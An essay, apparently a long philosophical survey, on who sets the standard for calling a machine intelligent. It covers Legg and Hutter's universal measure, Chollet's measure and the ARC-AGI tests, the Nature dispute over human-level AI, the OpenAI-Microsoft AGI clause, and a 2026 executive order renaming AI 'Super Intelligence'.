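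Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective". "Relative" might be the better word. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but not on anybody's opinion. In the same way, nobody's opinion affects an agent's score once we have fixed the reference machine. But "A is more intelligent than B" is then neither true nor false until somebody chooses a reference machine.

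### Attempts to narrow the choice

One proposal is to admit only very simple machines. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests picking the machine with the fewest states. That would exclude machines with elaborate traps built in, but someone would still have to decide what makes a machine simple. Markus Müller tried to avoid that decision by counting a machine as natural if other machines could imitate it with short programs. Leike and Hutter report that the calculation he needed has no solution.

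We could also start from a machine we trust and admit only machines that can imitate it, and be imitated by it, using short programs. Leike and Hutter object that somebody must then choose the trusted machine. By their figures, the filter might not exclude much either. If a dogmatic AIXI abandons its rule only when it expects less than a thousandth of the possible reward, the machine behind it needs only ten bits to imitate a trusted machine. The number of bits the trusted machine needs to imitate it grows with the length of the rule, but a rule like "do nothing" is very short.

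Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had already tried to find out how much the choice matters in practice. They accepted that no universal machine is canonical. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour agents good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents good with logical rules. For their test they chose BF, a language with only eight symbols, because almost any random string of them is a working program. They generated random programs, treated each as an environment and averaged the rewards an agent collected. They ran each program twice, reversing gains and losses the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

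They thought that a more complex machine ought to resemble the real world, so that each problem would be as likely in the test as in life. This seems to me the most attractive answer, because it justifies the weights. But it gives up some of the original ambition. An agent's score would measure how well it copes in our world, and an agent built for a very different one could do badly without being any less able to learn.

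Legg and Veness also point out that a very powerful agent would do well on any machine if it could practise first on sample environments. An ordinary AIXI that had met the trap before might know not to press the left button. This works less well for weaker agents, and every agent that could take a test is weaker than AIXI.

This problem is easier for people who work on prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. This would make scores comparable, but the standard would be a convention. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a stricter practice among mathematicians in this field, who prove only theorems that hold whichever machine is used.

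We can't do the same for intelligence, calling A more intelligent than B only when A scores higher on every machine. Another theorem of Leike and Hutter's shows that this rule would never rank one agent above another. If two agents act differently at some point, there is an environment that rewards the first forever from then on and gives the second nothing, and another that does the reverse. For each of these environments, there is a machine that gives it nearly all the weight, so each agent scores higher on some machine.

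The 2015 result still stands, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a badly chosen weighting can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well. But researchers have not abandoned the theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

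Even if people agreed on which machine to use, the measure would still favour simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits (about enough to store a dozen letters of text), yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor may be good advice for choosing between explanations, but it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple environments should count for more.

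### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a given task, either by building the solution into the program or by training it on enough examples. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Without its weights and averages, his formula is roughly:

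intelligence = difficulty of what was learned ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the knowledge the system has before it starts the task. Suppose two programs learn the same game equally well, its difficulty is 10, and both start with priors of 5. If one needs 5 units of experience and the other needs 95, their scores are 1 and 0.1, even though someone who watched them play afterwards could not tell them apart.

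One reason Chollet ties the measure to human priors is that a test comparing people with machines should not depend on knowledge that only one side has. People seem to be born with, or acquire very early, a sense that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, that things come in small countable numbers and that shapes have insides and edges. Psychologists call this *core knowledge*. A test that assumes only core knowledge gives neither side an advantage from knowing English or chess.

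Chollet's other reason is that he does not believe in intelligence for all possible tasks. The No Free Lunch theorems show that if every possible problem counts equally, no method of solving problems does better on average than any other. Critics have used the same theorems against Legg and Hutter, who reply that they do not count every problem equally. Their measure gives more weight to simple problems. Chollet avoids the difficulty by limiting his measure to the kinds of task that people can learn. Both measures therefore have to favour some problems over others.

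Chollet uses humans as a standard of comparison rather than as judges, so every human judge could still be wrong about how quickly a system learns. A realist may still be disappointed that his measure refers to humans at all. It is more awkward for the realist that Chollet also defines difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of programs, so in principle his measure needs a reference machine as well.

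Not everyone includes learning in the definition of intelligence. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines it as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones, well enough that chosen "distinguishers" cannot tell the new examples from the given ones. A language model frozen so that it can no longer learn may still count as intelligent by this definition. Ng treats Chollet's efficiency as a separate dimension.

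### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet published a test along with his definition. The ARC Prize organisation has replaced the test twice as systems improved, and the versions now form the ARC-AGI series.

| Version | Released | What the test-taker must do | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | OpenAI's o3 in December 2024: 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing |
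| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with rules that interact or depend on context | Single figures at launch; GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025: about 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it | GPT-5.5: 0.43%; Opus 4.7: 0.18%; GPT-6 Astra in September 2026: 62.7%, or 99.9% on another harness |

The first version lasted about five years. Its weakness was that programs could solve many of its puzzles by brute force, trying huge numbers of candidate rules until one fit. ARC-AGI-2 removed such puzzles and began to report the cost of each solution, since a system that spends a lot of money on a puzzle is not acquiring a skill efficiently. Within a year the best systems were solving more than half of its puzzles.

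ARC-AGI-3 was a bigger change because the test-taker has to gather evidence by acting, whereas earlier versions supplied it all at once. Each move counts as experience, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 environments, each made by hand and free of the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on. Replays showed that the two models often identified what a single action did but failed to work out the rule behind it. They also misidentified the environments as games from their training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted moves as a result.

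This version remained difficult for machines for about six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the testers had expected that machines would still need more moves than people even after they could finish the games. The testers had about 500 members of the public play the games and set each level's baseline at the median number of moves among those who completed it. With the harness that produced its higher scores, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

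Measured by moves, Astra acquires skills in these games more efficiently than people do. But the moves in a game are only a small part of the experience in Chollet's formula. Astra had also trained on an enormous amount of text, and the Tetris mistakes suggest that what models learn in training affects how they play. The human players had decades of prior experience too. Measured by money, Astra was less efficient than people. Its run at the maximum setting on that harness cost $17,332, which is at least $128 per environment even if spread over all 135. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

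ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove this, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. For the next version, it is considering how to test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. It is hard to see how 500 members of the public could supply the baseline for such tests.

### What the tests test

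ARC-AGI's designers plainly thought that its first version was missing something. Similarly, David Wechsler, who designed the IQ tests that became standard in the 1970s, thought that earlier ones relied too heavily on verbal questions and so underrated people who were deaf or were not native speakers. Both criticisms assume that a test can mismeasure intelligence, which is impossible if Boring was right in 1923 that intelligence is simply what the tests test. On his definition, each version of ARC-AGI introduced a new kind of intelligence, and ARC Prize never had a reason to replace one.

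Legg and Hutter use an example from mathematics to argue against defining intelligence by a test. A sequence of digits is random, roughly, if it contains no pattern. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, so people run many statistical tests instead. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. They think we should define a concept as well as we can and accept that our tests for it will be imperfect.

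Psychologists have a different answer, *construct validity*, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so psychologists check a test against predictions from a theory of intelligence. If the test measures intelligence, people should get about the same score when they retake it, and their scores should go with their results on other tests and at school, but should not depend on their eyesight. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is flawed. IQ tests do quite well by this standard. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ scores are stable and predict academic performance.

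A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. People who can remember long strings of digits and do sums quickly are often good at other mental tasks, which is why intelligence tests include such questions, but any cheap computer can do both. It is also unclear what a machine's scores should predict. Legg and Hutter mention the same problem with animals, since bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by number of offspring.

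They support their own measure partly by showing that it ranks simple agents as people would expect. An agent that learns from experience scores higher than one that acts at random, and an agent that plans two steps ahead scores higher than one that takes the nearest reward. Relying on people's expectations is not an objection in itself, since people came to trust thermometers in the same way. But mercury and air thermometers, which work quite differently, also turned out to agree closely between the freezing and boiling points of water. Measures of machine intelligence do not agree like that, and Leike and Hutter's results show that versions of a single measure can disagree almost completely.

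### How much human choice remains

In Legg and Hutter's measure, people choose to define success as reward, to favour simple environments and to use a particular reference machine. The rest is mathematics, though nobody can compute the result exactly. In Chollet's, people choose the range of tasks, the priors and what counts as experience, and his colleagues at ARC Prize also design every game by hand. Ng leaves the most undecided, because somebody has to pick both the concept and the distinguishers. Ng notes that the definition becomes the Turing test if the distinguishers are human judges trying to tell people's replies from a machine's.

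Some choices of this kind are no problem for realists. Temperature is real even though people chose the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and both scales agree on which of two pools is warmer. However, changing the reference machine can reverse the order of two agents, and so can counting dollars instead of moves. This is more like an athletics club deciding whether its best runner is the one who wins the marathon or the one who wins the 100 metres. The members decide which race to hold but not who wins it, and the result may surprise them all. Similarly, everyone could be wrong about how a system would score on a measure, but they would first have to agree on the measure. Someone could accept every count of Astra's moves and still deny that it is more intelligent than the median player of ARC-AGI-3.

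## The view that communities and institutions set it, and how they revise it

On the third view, the standard for intelligence is whatever the people who use the word "intelligent" have come to accept, so asking who sets it means asking who has a say. An athletics club can vote on what "best runner" means, but no single group controls "intelligent", which people learn from one another and apply to children, dogs and chess moves. They rarely vote on the standard, but they argue about it, write it into contracts and sometimes change it.

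Turing expected the standard to change. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, but predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People whose opinion changes have learned something about machines, whereas people whose use of words changes may only have started to call more things "thinking". It is hard to tell which has happened, because in both cases people who used to deny that machines think now say that they do.

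In its modest form, the view is that a community decides what "intelligent" means and the facts determine whether a system fits, as with a goal in football. In its bold form, the community's verdict itself makes a system intelligent, as members' votes make someone treasurer. The bold form sounds odd as an account of intelligence in general, but it fits some contracts well.

### Explication

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the example of fish to introduce *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. People who called whales fish were correct in the older everyday sense, in which a fish was roughly an animal that lives in water. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish when they found that a narrower concept, covering cold-blooded animals with gills, let them state many more general truths.

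Carnap held that the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should have exact rules of use and be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws. It should also be as simple as the other three requirements allow. An explication can meet these standards well or badly, but it can't be true or false, since it is a proposal about how to speak.

Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test is exact and simple but unfruitful, because it gives no reason to improve a test. Legg and Hutter's formula is exact once somebody chooses a reference machine, and it has led to many theorems. Its weak point is similarity to the ordinary concept of intelligence, since an absurdly large lookup table can count as intelligent under it.

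*Defining Intelligence*, a paper that draws on the psychology of mental testing, proposes a narrower use of the word "intelligence". A pupil who does well in an exam after drilling for it has shown achievement, which may or may not reflect intelligence. The paper argues that current ways of training and testing AI can be expected to produce artificial achievement or expertise. It links artificial general intelligence to what systems' performances on different tasks have in common. For example, if the systems that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at translation and planning, that would be evidence of a general ability. On this proposal, a high score on a single benchmark is weak evidence of intelligence, even if the benchmark is hard.

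Different purposes can call for different explications. A psychologist comparing machines with children may want to distinguish what a system has learned from what it can work out. An official deciding whether a system could break into a power station does not need that distinction, because the danger is the same either way. If both concepts serve their purposes well, the psychologist and the official may give opposite answers to "Is it intelligent?" without really disagreeing.

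### Disputes about words

English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. They settled this through usage, not by studying submarines. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought the question of whether machines can think was about as interesting as the question of whether submarines can swim.

One way to check whether he was right about a particular argument is to ban the disputed word and see what the two sides still disagree about. The philosopher David Chalmers set out this method in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Suppose one person calls GPT-6 Astra an AGI and another denies it. With "AGI" and "intelligent" banned, they can still ask whether Astra could run a clinic's front desk for a month without help, or learn a trade its training never covered. Any difference in their answers is a disagreement about Astra that someone could test. If they agree on every question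 of this kind, they disagree only about a word.

A dispute about a word may be worth having. People who agree on what a delivery rider does may still argue about whether he is an employee, because employees get sick pay. Philosophers call this *metalinguistic negotiation*. The two sides are arguing about how people should use the word "employee", though they seem to be describing the rider. The word "intelligent" also has practical consequences. Using it can help companies sell chips, and for several years the term "AGI" affected who owned some valuable software.

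### Withdrawing the word after a success

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would beat everybody. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might not always feel like playing. In 1996 Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings.

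Hofstadter dropped his criterion for intelligence rather than call Deep Blue intelligent. People have often done the same when machines succeeded at something, which understandably annoys AI researchers. Someone who revises a standard once may have learned something, but a community that revises it after every success, always to the machines' disadvantage, should wonder whether any success would satisfy it.

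The revisions could also have an innocent explanation. People want to know about a broad ability but can only test something narrow, such as chess. Narrow tests usually have shortcuts, which engineers are good at finding. Even fair-minded judges would therefore find one test after another too easy and keep raising the standard. So a rising standard doesn't by itself show prejudice, and each revision needs judging separately.

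Three marks seem to distinguish a legitimate revision from an excuse:

- People announced the new standard before they knew the result.
- They have evidence that the old test was a poor proxy for what they cared about.
- They apply the new standard to humans as well.

Hofstadter's revision lacks the first mark, since he had announced the opposite. It has the second, because he had expected a champion program to be good at much else, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Whether it has the third is less clear, because people still take a child's talent for chess as a sign of a good mind. The criterion can be the same for the child and for Deep Blue, even though this looks like a double standard. Chess can be a better test of a child because the child's talent may go with other abilities, and Deep Blue's did not.

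His revision still seems reasonable, so the first mark can't be essential. It is more like the rule that medical researchers should register what they will measure before a trial begins. A drug may work even if the researchers didn't follow that rule, but readers will want stronger evidence. ARC Prize protected itself this way by saying, before Astra's result, that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

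No mark is enough by itself, either. Somebody could announce in advance that no machine will ever count as intelligent, which would satisfy the first mark but make testing pointless, so an honest announcement has to include what would count. A critic could also require intelligent things to have had a mother. He can apply this standard to humans, since they all meet it, but he has no evidence that having a mother is what earlier tests were missing.

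The marks also apply to revisions that help machines. A company whose model fails a demanding test can choose an easier one and declare success. People who complain about moving goalposts tend to mention this less often than revisions that make tests harder.

### What researchers said their criteria were

One way to find a community's standard for intelligence is to ask its members. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025, and received 303 complete responses. Respondents saw a list of criteria with short definitions and ticked those that mattered to their own use of "intelligence". They also ticked those they thought current systems lacked. The list came partly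 from definitions Legg and Hutter had collected.

| Criterion | Meaning in the survey | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Learning or gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
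| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions by a strategy | 70% | 58% |
| Embodiment | Being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. Given a list of animals and machines, respondents called these systems intelligent less often than they did ants, but more often than amoebas. About 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be intelligent. Most (62%) thought no existing test measured intelligence adequately. Tests of generalisation were the most popular kind, with 37% support.

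Researchers in different fields and at different career stages chose much the same criteria, but they disagreed about whether current systems are intelligent. About 56% of students called them intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers did not. Respondents who aimed to build intelligent technology were also more likely to think it already existed. If people share a criterion but disagree about whether a system meets it, their dispute seems to be about the system.

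That may be premature, because two people who both tick "reasoning" can mean different things by it. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that several of their criteria lack clear definitions and could each use a separate survey. Many volunteers also quit after the background questions, when the survey began to ask what they meant by intelligence. Those who continued were mostly academics in Europe and North America with an interest in the subject. They had to answer yes or no on each criterion, and some complained that intelligence comes in degrees.

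The survey also recorded what researchers cared about before systems improved greatly. In September 2026, Astra found its way around an unfamiliar game without instructions, which is close to the adaptability described in the survey. A second survey could ask the same people whether they still think adaptability is lacking. If they do, they would need to say what Astra's games failed to test. If they now think adaptability never mattered much, their 2025 answers would count against them.

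### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that machines with general intelligence had already arrived. They started from the common idea that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they assumed that humans have it. They then removed some requirements that no individual human meets, such as mastering every subject or never making mistakes. Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, where the four work, explains that they also saw no reason why an intelligent system should work like a human brain or surpass one.

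Chen and colleagues next argue, much as Moor does, from how we judge other people. We go by what people say and how they solve problems, and the evidence builds up without any one test being decisive. They sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the middle includes gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

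This is an *inference to the best explanation*: accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. A teacher who reads a good essay concludes that the pupil understands the subject, because luck would be a far worse explanation. She would reconsider if she learned that the pupil had a phone under the desk.

In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know, including that engineers built these systems to produce humanlike output. He compares this to a grocery, where a glance is normally enough to tell that something is fruit, but would not be if we knew that many people had been making things that only look like fruit. He would give more credit to a silicon-based alien, because it had presumably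 evolved. He therefore denies that it is a bias to require more evidence from a computer than from a person who behaves in the same way.

He is surely right that a system's origin is relevant, but how much it matters depends on the behaviour. Fluent conversation is weak evidence in a system trained on an enormous amount of conversation, just as a good essay is weak evidence if the pupil could have copied it. Copying is a much worse explanation of a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved or published before. Maudlin, however, says that no output alone would persuade him, because a large enough lookup table could produce the same output. That is an objection to treating behaviour as the criterion, but it has less force against treating behaviour as evidence, since nobody thinks that Astra is a lookup table.

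In several of the other disagreements, both sides accept the same facts about language models but disagree about what counts as intelligence. Will Conner, another commenter, suggests that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals of its own. Chen and colleagues admit that language models typically act only when a user prompts them, but say that an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Critics also object that children learn from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. Chollet, by his own measure, would presumably call the faster learner more intelligent.

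Chen and colleagues do not always keep to a single criterion. Daniel Story points out in the same thread that they define general intelligence by human abilities, but accuse people who want it to include bodily skills of anthropocentric bias. They say that people would think a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Story agrees that it might be, but it could not do some of the tasks that humans do, so it might not have *general* intelligence as they define it. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task, but they would need to explain where cognition stops.

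They accuse sceptics of moving to harder criteria as the models meet the old ones. According to Johnson, they complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody asks of ordinary people. By the third mark of a fair revision, these demands are unreasonable as criteria for *human-level* intelligence, though they may be reasonable for a product. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a system that makes as many mistakes as a tired doctor without implying that the doctor is unintelligent.

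Two letters in *Nature* took the other side. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026) states its thesis in its title. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. He thinks the two are not on an equal footing, because we derived the concept of intelligence from human minds. In his view, intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do, and we don't need another. Language models already have a sufficient explanation, since engineers built them to predict the next piece of text by statistical methods. To show that a machine was intelligent, he argues, one would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

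The first part of Vannacci's reply is weaker than it seems, because a concept can apply to things quite unlike the examples from which people learned it. People presumably got the concept of flight from birds and insects, but aeroplanes also fly. He would have to show that the concept requires something that human minds have and language models lack.

Bergen rejects the factual claim in the second part. He says in Johnson's article that we have built highly capable systems without understanding why we succeeded, and that no one has a detailed account of how their abilities emerged. Vannacci grants that the steps behind a particular output are hard to retrace, but thinks knowing the general principle is enough. But "it predicts the next word" only describes what developers trained the system to do, not how the system does it. To predict the last line of a detective story, for example, it may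 have to work out who the murderer is.

His requirement also seems impossible to meet. Everything a computer program does follows from its mechanism, so a machine whose workings we understood could never qualify. Yet Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle. The requirement would also deny intelligence to the mathematician if neuroscientists could fully explain how the mathematician's brain produced the proof. He could exempt humans because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then he would be applying different standards to humans and machines.

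*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects more to the question than to the answer. It points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The change matters because, by 2026, people had been using the second term for years in business agreements, where it didn't need to mean the same as the first.

### The AGI clause

Under the terms of Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, and Microsoft's commercial rights would end if AGI arrived. Willison (2026) follows the wording of these terms over the next seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

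| Date | What the companies relied on | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter: systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work" | The public wording leaves this open |
| 2023, according to documents reported in December 2024 | Systems able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | A calculation of profits |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition, which the announcement does not give | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it |
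| February 2026 | The same definition and process | The same panel |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depend on technical progress | Apparently nobody |

The charter's definition explains what OpenAI hopes to build, but it would be hard to apply in a lawsuit. It does not specify how to count economically valuable work, or whether a system outperforms a human if it works faster but makes odder mistakes. Each company also had a reason to interpret it in its own favour. Microsoft would lose rights when AGI arrived, so OpenAI would gain from an early arrival and Microsoft from a late one.

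The profit threshold was much easier to apply, but as an explication of general intelligence it does badly on similarity. The figure came from the terms of the earliest investments and had nothing to do with minds. A system could reach it by being extremely good at selling advertisements, and nearly all humans would fail to reach it. Chen and colleagues similarly say that profitability may result from general intelligence but does not define it.

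The threshold made some sense for its actual purpose, though. Investors wanted to be paid before they lost their rights, and a threshold set in money protects them better than one based on a theory of cognition. Calling it "AGI" was the problem, because it invited people to think that financial accounts could show that a new kind of mind exists.

OpenAI (2025) announced the expert panel that October. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. But reaching AGI would no longer end Microsoft's rights to models and products, which would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would sit on the panel.

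On 27 April 2026 OpenAI said that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and *The Verge* both took this to mean that the clause no longer applied. The companies seem to have dealt with the difficulty of defining AGI by removing the need for a definition.

### The claims of September 2026

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Huang announced that AGI had arrived. In his post, reproduced in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), he also wrote that about 100,000 NVIDIA processors were behind the model and another 400,000 were on their way. It was his second such announcement that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He had based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents, programs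 that carry out tasks for their users.

Brockman replied that "we're now moving into the AGI era", and added that people could date it from this model, the last one or the next one. His post doesn't say what increases from one model to the next, which is a bigger problem than the vague date. Chen and colleagues also deny that general intelligence has a sharp threshold. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult either, except in the legal sense, but we know what is changing as the child grows up.

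The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of such claims, made a similar complaint. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as saying that Huang's post felt like "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met only one or two of the points. Other people may choose different points, but they can check his. ARC Prize had better evidence than most for calling Astra an AGI, but declined to do so.

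Huang sells the chips and Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, though neither fact makes either of them wrong. But the people who made these claims risked little by making them. Under the terms of October 2025, if OpenAI had formally declared AGI, the declaration would have gone to the panel, with revenue and research rights at stake. If Willison is right about the clause, by September OpenAI's president could talk about an AGI era without affecting what Microsoft was owed.

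### The order to say "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, but does not change existing regulations or contracts. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text.

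The order justifies the new name on the grounds that "today's frontier systems" can do much more than imitate human intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's own explanation: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." He seems to have taken "artificial" to mean "fake", but in "artificial intelligence" it can simply mean "made by people", as in "artificial light".

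For now, however, its definition of "Super Intelligence" is the one federal law already used for "artificial intelligence", which is not limited to frontier systems. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. An email spam filter appears to qualify. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out. A federal report could therefore call a system super intelligent when no researcher would, and both could be correct under their own definitions.

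The order adopted the term first, whereas Carnap would have had people work out a more exact concept before using it. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects what the technology can do. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that only Congress can change the definition in the statute. If Congress did, laws that rely on the present definition could cover more or fewer systems. The order itself imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties.

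Trump has wanted to go further. Arnold & Porter report that on 8 October he called people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY". Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reports in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) that he wrote on 28 November that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the new term mandatory. The post did not itself create a rule, and the order gives the commission no power to impose one on the public.

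### What a decision can settle

The bold form of the view is more or less right about a status that exists only within a contract or a statute, because institutions have power over their own records and dealings even when they make mistakes. If a referee wrongly awards a goal, the goal counts, and a photograph showing that the ball did not cross the line won't change the result. If the expert panel had verified AGI, the revenue share would have ended, even if most researchers thought the panel had been foolish. The naming order likewise determines what an agency should put on its website.

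The panel's verdict would not have given OpenAI's systems any new abilities, and an email filter doesn't catch more junk because the government calls it super intelligent. A decision also can't settle whether two groups of people mean the same thing. The order binds federal agencies, but state laws and international technical standards still use the term "artificial intelligence", so a company that deals with all three may have to keep track of which term each uses.

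Decisions about criteria can indirectly affect machines' abilities. If a large payment depends on a system reaching a threshold, developers have a reason to build one that reaches it. A community that adopted adaptability as its standard might therefore end up with more adaptable machines than one that adopted profit, regardless of what people called them.

So on the modest form of the view, a whole community can be wrong. Its members may misjudge whether a system meets their standard, just as they might all miss the same handball. Their standard may also serve their purpose badly, as an investor might discover on reading the charter's definition. But on this view, if they use the word by their own agreed standard and get all the facts right, they can't be mistaken about whether the system is intelligent.

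Everyone with a say in these decisions has been human: the researchers, the companies, the proposed panel and the president. American law also defines the machines as working towards "human-defined objectives". Somebody presumably gave the compressors an objective when they started, but no human prescribed the rule by which they now rate one another. A court would have to decide whether a program that worked only by that rule still met the statute's definition of artificial intelligence or super intelligence.

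## The view that machines could set criteria of their own

Some philosophers think it is an accident that only people have decided what counts as intelligence, since until recently nothing else could take part in the argument. If machines could take part, they might adopt criteria that no human had prescribed, and a system could then be intelligent by their standard even if every human judge denied it.

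Turing came close to this view in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He imagined a machine that stores, indexes and learns from its experiences, with some education and an element of chance. He expected such machines to outstrip our "feeble powers", partly because they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

Turing's remark is about practice and doesn't mention standards. Two chess players can improve by playing each other without a teacher, but the rules of chess still determine who won, and conversation has no such rules. If the machines' talk went beyond what people could follow, only the machines could tell a sharp reply from a dull one. The remark is compatible with that possibility but isn't an argument for it.

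### Bratton on looking for the wrong thing

In *Outing A.I.*, a 2015 essay for the *New York Times*, the design and technology writer Benjamin Bratton argued that people will overlook artificial intelligence if they define it by its likeness to themselves. He blamed an "anthropocentric fallacy". A machine succeeds in the imitation game by passing as human, and audiences learn from films to look out for anger, jealousy or pride. But a mature AI might have none of these, and people who are watching for a malevolent robot may pay no attention to a program that trades shares in milliseconds. AI could therefore "emerge in forms that are needlessly difficult to recognize", which would increase its risks and delay its benefits.

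In the book chapter *Outing Artificial Intelligence*, Bratton (2015) objects that Turing's game encourages people to measure machines against "a false norm of exemplary human intelligence". This is a little unfair to Turing, who accepted that an intelligent machine might do badly at the game. Bratton admits that it is easier to give up the norm than to work out what role human intelligence should have afterwards.

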